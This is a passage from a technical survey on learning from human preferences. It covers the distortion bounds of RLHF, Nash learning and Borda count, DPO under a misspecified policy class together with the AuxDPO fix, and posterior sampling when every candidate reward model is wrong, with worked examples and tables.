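Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the highest achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that every annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that data are unlimited. They also treat one prompt at a time, with a free choice of probabilities over responses. Their results centre on the factor

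F = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when it is large. If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below F when there are many options. The example with the special option comes within 0.1% of this limit as the number of options grows.

Nash learning, which looks for a von Neumann winner among policies, achieves F. The proof replaces the curved link with straight lines. If one annotator has utilities u and v for two responses, then

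σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

Here ¼ is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. The right side is linear in u and v, so averaging over annotators and responses turns them into mean utilities. Let U be the mean utility of the Nash policy and U* that of the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the best policy, so

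0 ≤ U/4 − ℓU*

and U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals F. The argument doesn't require a single reward function that describes the whole population.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's comparisons and then trains the language model to obtain a high reward. If there is no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the trained model always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the same result in this setting, because Gölz and colleagues allow the policy to take any form.

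They prove that the distortion of this choice is at most F². Their proof uses the linear bound twice, first to show that the Borda winner can't be much worse than its average opponent, and then to compare it with the best response. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove a bound of 2F for Borda count with equally weighted opponents:

| β | Nash learning: F | Borda count: F² | Borda count: 2F |
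|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound is lower only when β is above about 3.8. For large β, it is nearly the best possible, because Gölz and colleagues construct populations where the distortion of Borda count is close to β. So in the worst case, RLHF loses about twice as much as Nash learning when annotators are fairly consistent, and only slightly more when they are very noisy.

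The gap becomes much wider if the policy must stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. The following example uses their construction with β = 10 and our numbers:

| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 in 2,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response a has about 200 times the mean utility of response b and beats it 73% of the time. But if a third response, c, appears in the comparison data 10,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Because a few people like b very much, it beats c 0.055% of the time, while a does so only 0.037% of the time. The fitted model therefore gives b the higher reward.

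This would be harmless if the policy could choose c. But suppose the reference policy splits nearly all its probability equally between a and b, and gives c so little that the trained policy cannot choose it. If the policy can move freely enough between a and b, RLHF puts nearly all its probability on b. Nash learning uses the direct comparisons of a with b and chooses a. Its distortion is at most F for every reference policy, every limit on moving away from that policy, and every comparison distribution that covers all the options.

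That guarantee needs enough data on the pairs that matter. In the example, only about one comparison in 50 million is between a and b, so in practice Nash learning would have no data on that pair either. Collecting comparisons from the reference policy would help both methods. Nearly all the data would then compare a with b, and the Bradley–Terry fit would rank a first.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when comparisons come from the reference policy. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β. Haghtalab, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* with Oko, Ulichney and others. That paper is more favourable to RLHF, which its subtitle calls "a decent utilitarian aligner". It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards and focuses on the mismatch between the comparison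 data and the starting model's outputs.

### The case for Borda count

Borda count can do better than Nash learning in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings when annotators are noiseless. If the options are spread fairly evenly over the range of utilities, percentiles are a good substitute for utilities.

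In this version of the 60/40 example, the annotators are noiseless and there are eight more options. The majority rank all eight below B, and the minority rank them between B and A. A's Borda count is 60% and B's is 93%, close to their mean utilities of 0.60 and 0.94. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, but Nash learning always picks A, because 60% of people prefer A to every other option.

The advantage depends on which other options people compare. If everyone ranks the eight extra options below both A and B, A's Borda count is 95.6% and B's is 93.3%, so the fit ranks A first. Duplicates can also change the order. Halpern and colleagues argue that near-duplicates are especially common with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

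Borda count also compares well with other voting rules when annotators rank all the options with Bradley–Terry noise, as Alipour and Goyal assume. Its 2F bound on distortion holds for any number of options, and the Copeland rule has the same bound. The distortion of *plurality*, which picks the option that most people rank first, grows at least in proportion to the smaller of the number of options and e^β. Choosing a random person's favourite has a distortion proportional to the number of options.

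Part of Borda count's disadvantage against Nash learning comes from always choosing one winner. Alipour and Goyal prove that any rule that picks a single winner from pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about ⅝β for large β. No such rule can therefore improve on Borda count's worst case by more than a factor of about 1.6. Nash learning achieves a distortion of β/2 because it can randomise.

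Whether the Borda winner is a good choice also depends on what we want from an aggregate. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to extreme utilities hurts minorities with a pressing need, such as students who rely on Pell Grants, but that serving whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

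Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best can falsely claim to prefer green to red. Red then gets 4 votes, green 5 and blue 6, so the fit ranks blue first.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how a mixture can affect a real reward model. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The standard is hidden context, because the reward model doesn't see which one applied. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

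| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model learns a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that the response does well by one standard and badly by another. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This method can be used without knowing which standard an annotator used, but using it means choosing to avoid responses that people disagree about.

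Another approach is to give different people different answers. In the 60/40 population, always giving B yields a mean utility of 0.94, while giving each group its favourite yields 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as people in one country and people in one profession. Someone in both groups can receive only one answer, so solving a separate problem for each group isn't enough. The paper's algorithm learns a single policy that depends on all of a user's groups. As data accumulate, the upper bound on the policy's distortion approaches F for every group at once.

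The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone in it has the same favourite and the policy may choose that favourite freely. In an experiment that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The developer must choose the groups in advance, and the system needs data on who belongs to each. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if membership is unrelated to what people want, no algorithm limited to one comparison per person can guarantee any group a distortion below F.

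## Direct preference optimisation with too small a policy class

In the previous section, every response had its own reward parameter, so only the preference model could be wrong. Now suppose that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, but the reward class is too small. The reward class is normally too small in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, so its reward class depends on which policies the language model can represent.

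### How a policy becomes a reward function

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before preference training, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. (In the previous section, β measured how consistent annotators were.) If π can be any distribution, the solution is

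π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. DPO therefore treats β log(π/π_ref) as the *implicit reward* of the policy π, puts it into the Bradley–Terry model and fits π by maximum likelihood. With β = 0.1, doubling a response's probability raises its implicit reward by about 0.07.

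This derivation assumes that π can take any form. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what happens when it can't. A policy with d parameters θ has at most a d-dimensional set of implicit rewards, whereas an unrestricted reward function needs a separate number for every response to every prompt. Even 8 billion parameters are few by comparison, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token responses to a single prompt. Close to the reference policy, whose parameters are θ₀, the implicit reward is approximately

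β ∇log π_ref(y|x) · (θ − θ₀)

This is a linear reward class whose features are the gradients of the reference model's log-probabilities, so the features are fixed before anyone collects comparisons.

Proposition 1 of the paper applies the KL projection from the start of this report to this class, weighting each pair by n, the number of times it was compared. If the class contains the true reward, DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, the policy DPO finds depends on n.

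### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses to one prompt, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 2.

The implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a constant. For every θ, the third response's reward is exactly halfway between the other two. Under the true rewards, the first response is in the middle, so no θ fits.

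Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

2n₁₂ [σ(2βθ) − 0.269] + n₁₃ [σ(βθ) − 0.731] + n₂₃ [σ(βθ) − 0.119] = 0

The three numbers are the true probabilities that response 1 beats 2, that 1 beats 3, and that 3 beats 2. If nearly all the data compare 1 with 3, the middle bracket must be close to zero, so βθ is close to 1. With β = 10, our choice for this example, θ is then about 0.1. A positive θ makes the best response less likely and the second-best more likely:

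| Policy, with β = 10 | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2 |
| DPO, nearly all data on 1–3 | 0.100 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.968 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.014 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.018 |

The changes are small only because β = 10 keeps the policy close to the reference. With β = 1, the same unbalanced data push θ towards 1, which cuts the probability of the best response to 9% and the mean reward to 1.85.

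Less extreme data can cause the same problem. Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example with 50 comparisons of 1 with 3 and five of each other pair. DPO ended at θ = 0.40, which matches our calculation for β = 1, and the probability of the best response fell to 21%. With ten comparisons of each pair, however, θ was −0.43 and the mean reward rose to about 2.17.

The sign of the derivative at θ = 0 shows which counts avoid the problem. DPO moves in the right direction exactly when

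n₁₃ < 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO therefore starts to favour the wrong response only when comparisons of 1 with 3 make up almost 65% of the data. Comparing 1 with 2 is the most effective remedy, because changing θ moves their implicit rewards in opposite directions, so the difference between them changes twice as fast as the difference between either one and response 3. If all the data compare 1 with 2, βθ is −½.

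The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so the failure isn't due to rare responses. Gopalan and colleagues use this example to show that DPO can fail to find the best policy even when the reference policy has good coverage.

### What RLHF does with the same policies

If the first stage of RLHF has learned the true rewards, the second stage can't lower the mean reward, because the reference policy already has a mean reward of 2 and incurs no penalty.

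When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, and Gopalan and colleagues show that RLHF takes approximately one natural-gradient step:

θ ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ v

Here v is the average of r(y)∇log π_ref(y) over responses from the reference policy, and F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_ref(y)∇log π_ref(y)ᵀ. In the example, v is (2 − 3)/3 = −⅓ and F is ⅔, so θ is about −0.05, compared with the exact answer of −0.053.

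This step is also a least-squares regression of the true reward on the gradient features, with each response weighted by its reference probability. For small reward differences, DPO is a least-squares regression too, but weights each pair by its share of the data. By our calculation, the two regressions have the same solution if both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, which explains why DPO with equal counts comes close to RLHF in the table. The reversal requires comparisons that the reference policy wouldn't have produced, as can happen when developers reuse a dataset of other models' responses.

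Drawing pairs from the reference policy doesn't help if the best policy is far from it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of policy class, but the first two responses are equally good and the third is worse, for example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. With equal counts of each pair, DPO stays at θ = 0 for every β, because responses 1 and 2 tie and their wins against 3 push θ equally hard in opposite directions. One third of its answers are still the bad response.

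RLHF can do much better here. Moving θ far in either direction makes one good response almost certain, and we calculate that the gain in reward outweighs the penalty when β is below ⅓. With β = 0.1, the bad response's probability falls to about 0.005%.

### Adding the missing dimensions

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO meant to reach RLHF's solution without training a reward model. It uses the fact that, near the reference policy, RLHF depends on the rewards only through v, and many reward functions have the same v. In the three-response example, v is (r₁ − r₂)/3, so rewards of (2, 3, 1) and (−½, ½, 0) lead to the same policy, but only the second is in the class of implicit rewards.

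AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable δ(y) to each response's implicit reward, subject to the constraint that the δs contribute nothing to v. In the example, this means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same δ. If response 3 has δ = 0, the fit has to satisfy

βθ + δ = 1 (response 1 over 3)

−βθ + δ = 2 (response 2 over 3)

The solution is βθ = −½ and δ = 1.5, which also gives the correct difference between 1 and 2. Because the fit now matches every pair exactly, the counts no longer affect it. In the paper's test, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and a mean reward of 2.20 with both sets of counts.

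The guarantee holds only for large β. In that test β appears to be 1, which puts the exact RLHF solution at about θ = −1.0, with a mean reward of 2.42. AuxDPO moved in the right direction, but only half as far as the exact solution.

The theorem also doesn't cover the version used for language models. It gives every possible response its own δ, so there are far more δs than parameters. In practice, only the responses in the dataset have one. The training set, UltraFeedback, has about 340,000 pairs and therefore about 680,000 δs, while the model has 8 billion trainable parameters. The constraint has one equation per parameter, and normally only δ = 0 satisfies them all, which gives ordinary DPO. The implementation therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps the δs away from zero.

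It did well in experiments all the same. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten options each. IPO and DPOP are two other variants of DPO. The model's accuracy before training was 25.4%:

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |

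They also measured how often three models gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one, on MMLU-Pro and on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. The differences were largest for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, where DPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B by 8% relative to the untrained model and AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

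If misspecification is the reason AuxDPO helps, its advantage should be largest when few parameters are trainable. The paper reports a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, which fits this explanation. But it did not compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF on language models, so the experiments can't show whether AuxDPO came close to RLHF's solution.

### When the reward model is too small as well

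RLHF did better in the examples above because its first stage had learned the true rewards. Suppose its reward model could represent only multiples of (1, −1, 0), like DPO's implicit reward. With nearly all the data on 1–3, it would learn rewards of about (1, −1, 0), and the second stage would end at θ = 0.1, as DPO does.

Shi and colleagues work out the possible cases, assuming unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with both responses in each pair drawn from the reference policy. They judge policies by true reward minus the KL penalty:

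| Reward class contains the true reward? | Policy class contains the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy, and RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | The two are equal if the reward class matches the implicit rewards; otherwise either can win |

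The third row reverses the earlier example. The rewards are still 1, 1 and 0, but now the policy can be any distribution, and the reward model must give the third response the average of the other two rewards. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and finds the optimal policy.

DPO also needs the correct link function to succeed here. Kallus tested it on synthetic data where the policy class was adequate but the link was an average of two shifted logistic curves. DPO performed worse as the curves moved apart.

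When the policy and reward classes are both too small, a wrong reward can help. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the true rewards are again 1, 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the only available reward function wrongly ranks response 1 above response 2. RLHF therefore moves towards response 1, which happens to reduce the probability of response 3, the bad one, from 33% to 24%. Its penalised reward is 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO, which stays at the reference policy. In another example, RLHF has the larger reward class and still scores lower than DPO, though by our calculation the difference is only about 0.000005.

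Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach a conclusion similar to the third row of the table for finite data. They assume linear rewards and log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in some features up to a constant for each prompt. Let ε be the largest gap between the true reward and the nearest linear one. Apart from estimation error and the cost of the KL penalty, the bounds on the shortfall are

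RLHF: 2ε

DPO: the smaller of 2ε and a constant times β · KL(π_θ‖π*)

where π_θ is the best log-linear policy and π* is the optimal policy under the penalty. More data doesn't reduce RLHF's term. For DPO, Nika and colleagues suggest setting β proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO's term then goes to zero as n grows, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

This proviso is strong. The quantity β · KL(π_θ‖π*) equals the penalised reward that π_θ loses compared with π*, so the bound is small only if the policy class contains a nearly optimal policy. Nika and colleagues assume for this result that the optimal penalised policy is log-linear.

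The example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 shows why the assumption is needed. Some policies in its class give the best response almost every time, so the best policy in the class loses very little when β is small. But if nearly all the data compare response 1 with response 3, DPO sets θ to about 1/β. As β shrinks, the resulting policy gives response 1 almost every time and gets a reward of about 2 instead of 3.

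Shi and colleagues also give a bound for DPO that holds for a policy class of any size. The penalised reward lost is at most the largest error that DPO's learned implicit reward makes in the difference between any two responses' rewards. In the same example this error is 3, because DPO places response 2 two points below response 1 when its true reward is one point above. The best implicit reward in the class would reduce the largest error to 1.5, but DPO is not guaranteed to find it.

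A different problem is that if the reference policy strongly favours a worse response, even the optimal penalised policy may still favour it (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*).

### Collecting new comparisons

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy during training, which changes the weights in the projection. Shi and colleagues show that this can help when the policy class and the reward class are both too small. In their example, the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and the policy class is the one-parameter class above with θ between −2 and 2. RLHF's reward class matches the implicit rewards of these policies.

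When the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, DPO and RLHF both stop at θ = 0.76. Comparisons of response 1 with the other responses favour a larger θ, but response 2 almost always beats response 3, and a larger θ makes the model predict that 3 beats 2. As online DPO shifts towards response 1, it collects fewer comparisons of 2 with 3, and by our calculation θ rises to 2. Its mean reward is then 21.0, compared with 15.8 for the other two methods.

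If the true rewards are 12, 12 and 0, online DPO still stays at the reference policy, where the mean reward is 8, because the two good responses pull equally in opposite directions. RLHF with the true rewards moves to one end of the allowed range, where the mean reward is 10.6. So new comparisons can't always make up for a policy class that is too small, even with Shi and colleagues' method of choosing pairs, which is designed to bring online DPO closer to RLHF. Theory for this kind of training often assumes that the problem doesn't arise. For example, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) assumes that the class contains the target policy and notes that its results would otherwise need an additional error term.

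Shi and colleagues tested the cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when RLHF had the true reward and the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too. These are small experiments with three random seeds, but the results agree with the theory.

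### Why policies are harder to represent than rewards

Which case applies to a real language model depends on both the reward model class and the policy class, and can't be determined from their sizes alone. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. The reward model looks more likely to be too small, but its task is easier.

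A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose one token at a time. The optimal policy gives each next token a probability proportional to

π_ref(token) · exp(q/β)

For the last token, q is the reward of the whole response. For earlier tokens, q is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(q/β) over possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the reference model. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer to a sum and 0 otherwise. The reward model only has to identify the right number, but the policy's first token already has to reflect how likely each opening is to lead to that number, which also depends on how the reference model tends to continue.

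This matters even when both classes are large enough, because a more complicated target can require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses where the part of the reward to be learned depends on only k of d features. A reward learner can use this sparsity to achieve a mean-square error in reward differences of at most order √(k log d / n) after n comparisons. DPO's target involves the reference model and can depend on all d features, so its error is at least of order d/n.

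These bounds favour the reward learner only while the number of comparisons, n, is below about d²/(k log d). With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, that is about 14,500 comparisons, ignoring constants. In the paper's experiment, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, the reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward appeared as the number of comparisons fell.

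## Posterior sampling when every candidate reward is wrong

DPO and RLHF each commit to a single fitted reward. A learner that uses posterior sampling keeps a probability for every candidate reward, and explores by drawing a reward at random from this distribution and acting on it. Its guarantees assume that these probabilities are correct, but they can be wrong in two ways. With a *poor prior*, the true reward is among the candidates but starts with a very small probability, which enough data will correct. More data can't correct a *wrong class*, where the true reward isn't among the candidates, because it only shifts probability from one wrong candidate to another.

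### Two draws from one posterior

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to tasks where a policy takes a series of actions. Each action in each state has an unknown reward, and a run of the task is worth the sum of its rewards. In each round, the algorithm:

1. draws a model of the rewards and the environment from the posterior, and computes the best policy under that model
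2. does the same with a second, independent draw
3. runs both policies and asks a person which run was better
4. updates the posterior by Bayes' rule

Early on, the two draws usually differ, so the comparison is informative. As the posterior narrows, they agree more often, and exploration decreases without a schedule.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that the learner's average regret eventually vanishes. They measure *Bayesian* regret, which averages over true rewards drawn from the learner's own prior. Their analysis builds on an argument by Russo and Van Roy, which is simplest when there are K options and the learner sees rewards. If the true reward came from the prior and outcomes follow the assumed likelihood, then the true reward and the learner's draw have the same distribution given the data so far. The learner therefore plays each option with the probability that it is best. It can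 then expect a large loss only in rounds where it also expects to learn a lot about which option is best, and there is a limited amount to learn. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting bound on regret per round as √(K ln K/(2T)), or 0.0034 for 10 options and a million rounds.

The likelihood matters as much as the prior. Novoseller and colleagues assume a linear link in their proof, so the probability of winning is ½ plus the difference in reward. The kettle preferences violate this assumption. Given the two 75% win rates, a linear link predicts that Medium always beats Long, but Medium wins 90% of the time.

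### A true model with little prior mass

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, show how a poor prior affects regret when there are two actions and two candidate models. If the true model has prior probability p, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. They prove matching lower bounds for both cases.

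The hard case for small p can be read as a problem about comparisons. A new option beats a reference option with probability ½ + δ under the true model and ½ − δ under a rival model. The learner can also choose the reference, which ties with itself and so gives no information about which model is true. At first, the learner tries the new option in only a fraction p of rounds. It needs about 1/δ² trials to tell the models apart, which takes about 1/(pδ²) rounds, and it loses δ in nearly all of those rounds. The loss is largest when δ is about 1/√(pT). Telling the models apart then takes about all T rounds, and the total loss is about √(T/p).

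For a million rounds, leaving out constants (which are well below 1 in the lower bounds), the regret is:

| Prior probability of the favoured model | Regret if it is true | Regret if its rival is true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 707 | 1,414 |
| 90% | 316 | 3,162 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100,000 |

The two columns always multiply to T, so a prior that improves the learner's performance tenfold when the prior is right worsens it tenfold when the prior is wrong.

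If the true model is in the class, unlucky data are unlikely to greatly reduce its posterior probability. Liu and Li show that the reciprocal of this probability has a constant expected value, whichever actions the learner takes, because when outcomes come from the true model, the ratio of any rival's likelihood to the true model's averages exactly 1. The true model's probability therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. If no candidate is true, there is no such guarantee for the candidate that would lead to the best actions.

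### Which way the evidence moves

In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyze the smallest interesting case, with two arms and two models, when both models are wrong. Model 1 recommends arm 1 and Model 2 recommends arm 2. The learner plays arm 1 with probability equal to its current belief in Model 1.

After each round, Bayes' rule adds the log-likelihood ratio of the outcome to the log-odds of Model 1 against Model 2. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the expected values of this ratio when the learner plays arm 1 and arm 2, respectively. A positive value means that Model 1's predictions for that arm are closer to the truth in KL divergence, so the arm's outcomes favour Model 1 on average. The signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂ determine the long-run behaviour.

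We can apply the same test to comparisons by letting each arm be an option that the learner compares with a fixed reference. If the arm's true win rate is g and the models predict u and v, then

Δ = g ln(u/v) + (1−g) ln((1−u)/(1−v))

In our example, the true win rates are 0.55 for arm 1 and 0.70 for arm 2, so a learner that plays arm 1 loses 0.15 per round:

| Regime | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Long-run loss per round |
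|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.129 | −0.178 | 0 or 0.15 |
| Uniformly dominant | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.15 |
| Self-defeating | 0.90, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.95 | −0.401 | 0.318 | 0.066 |

In the *self-confirming* regime, each model predicts the arm it recommends fairly well and badly underestimates the other. A learner that leans towards Model 1 mostly plays arm 1, whose outcomes favour Model 1, so it leans further. It eventually becomes certain of one model, and which one depends on early luck. We estimate that a learner starting from even odds settles on arm 1 about 35% of the time. It then loses 0.15 per round and never discovers its mistake, because it no longer plays arm 2. Dai and colleagues show that both outcomes are *Berk–Nash equilibria*, meaning that the action is optimal given the belief and the belief is pseudo-true, the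 best available fit to the data that the action generates.

In the *uniformly dominant* regime, one model predicts both arms more accurately, and the posterior always concentrates on that model. Dai and colleagues list the regret as zero, but this holds only if that model recommends the better arm. In our example, Model 1 predicts both win rates to within 10 percentage points, while Model 2 is off by at least 25. But Model 1 ranks the arms in the wrong order, so the learner plays arm 1, the worse arm, forever.

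In the *self-defeating* regime, each model predicts too high a win rate for the arm it ranks best. When the learner believes Model 1, it plays arm 1 and expects to win 90% of the time, but wins only 55%. It then shifts to Model 2 and plays arm 2, where it expects to win 95% of the time but wins 70%. Dai and colleagues prove that the learner's belief never settles and keeps fluctuating according to a fixed long-run distribution.

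The loss in this regime follows from a short calculation. Since the log-odds don't drift off in either direction, the evidence from the two arms must cancel in the long run. If f is the share of rounds in which the learner plays arm 1, then

f Δ₁ + (1−f) Δ₂ = 0

This gives f = 0.44, and a loss of 0.44 × 0.15 = 0.066 per round.

Dai and colleagues prove their theorems for Gaussian rewards, though they argue that the classification depends mainly on the signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂. The long-run distribution is smooth in the Gaussian case, but it need not be with wins and losses, because each observation can change the log-odds by only four fixed amounts. The argument about which direction the evidence moves the log-odds should still hold.

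In their pricing example, the direction of the modelling error determines whether the shop can keep switching prices forever. The shop chooses between a high and a low price, using two models that differ only in the overall level of demand. If both models underestimate how strongly customers react to price, the high price sells less than either predicts, which favours the model that recommends the low price. The low price can then sell more than either predicts, which favours the other model, and if so the shop switches back and forth forever. If both models overestimate the reaction, endless switching can't happen, and the shop eventually sticks to one price, possibly the wrong one.

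The test is more useful for understanding failures than for preventing them, because it requires the true win rates. With two arms, anyone who knows those rates already knows which arm is better.

### Duels between two sampled options

Dueling posterior sampling draws both options from the posterior, so neither is a fixed reference. With only two options, this removes the feedback between belief and data. The learner either compares an option with itself, which provides no information, or compares the two options with each other. All its evidence is therefore about one pair, and the posterior comes to favor the model that better predicts preferences between those two options.

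That model can still be wrong about which option is better. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, and one model predicts 95% while the other predicts 45%. The second model is much closer to the truth in KL divergence, so the learner settles on B. With three or more options, the learner's beliefs again influence which pairs it compares, so its behaviour can be self-confirming or self-defeating.

### More than two models

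For each model in a larger finite class, Dai and colleagues compute the vector of average changes in log-odds that the model's recommended action produces. The overall drift is the average of these vectors, weighted by the learner's current beliefs. The belief can stay spread over all the models only if some weighting makes this average zero. If none does, the learner eventually rules out at least one model, and the same test applies to those that remain.

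Even if the vectors can cancel, the belief may not stay near the balance point. Dai and colleagues give sufficient conditions under which it keeps fluctuating among all the models, and others under which it drops some of them. These conditions don't cover every case, and the paper doesn't rule out more complicated cycles.

If the components of the vectors are random, independent and symmetric around zero, the chance that m vectors can cancel is 2^(1−m), which is 50% for two models and 0.2% for ten. Large classes should therefore usually shrink to one or a few models. In practice, though, candidate rewards tend to share features and therefore errors, so their vectors are unlikely to be independent.

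An earlier paper, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025), proves that the total probability of models outside a "pseudo-truth set" shrinks exponentially fast, whatever the learner does. A model is outside this set if some other model predicts clearly better on every action. In our self-confirming and self-defeating examples, neither model predicts better on both arms, so both are in the set and the theorem doesn't exclude either. Dai also simulated learners that assumed a quadratic reward when the true one had a different shape. Their most probable parameters didn't converge to a single point, and their average regret levelled off above zero.

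### Paying for bad predictions

Cai and colleagues bound the regret without classifying the errors. Their learner predicts each option's outcomes one after another, and its *excess loss* is how much higher its total log loss over T outcomes is than that of the true model, averaged over the options. They prove that

regret per round ≤ √(K ln K/(2T)) + √(K · excess loss/2)

The first term is the usual bound for posterior sampling, and the second is the penalty for using the wrong model. The proof compares the real world with a hypothetical one that behaves exactly as the learner believes, where the usual bound applies because the learner's model is correct. The two worlds have different distributions over possible tables of outcomes, and the KL divergence between these distributions is K times the excess loss. Regret per round is between 0 and 1, so by Pinsker's inequality its average differs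 between the two worlds by at most the second term.

The result allows any predictor, including one that doesn't correspond to a prior and a likelihood. It assumes that options are independent and that the order of outcomes doesn't matter, and it holds on average over problems drawn from the true distribution. It carries over directly to comparisons with a fixed reference, where the outcomes are wins and losses.

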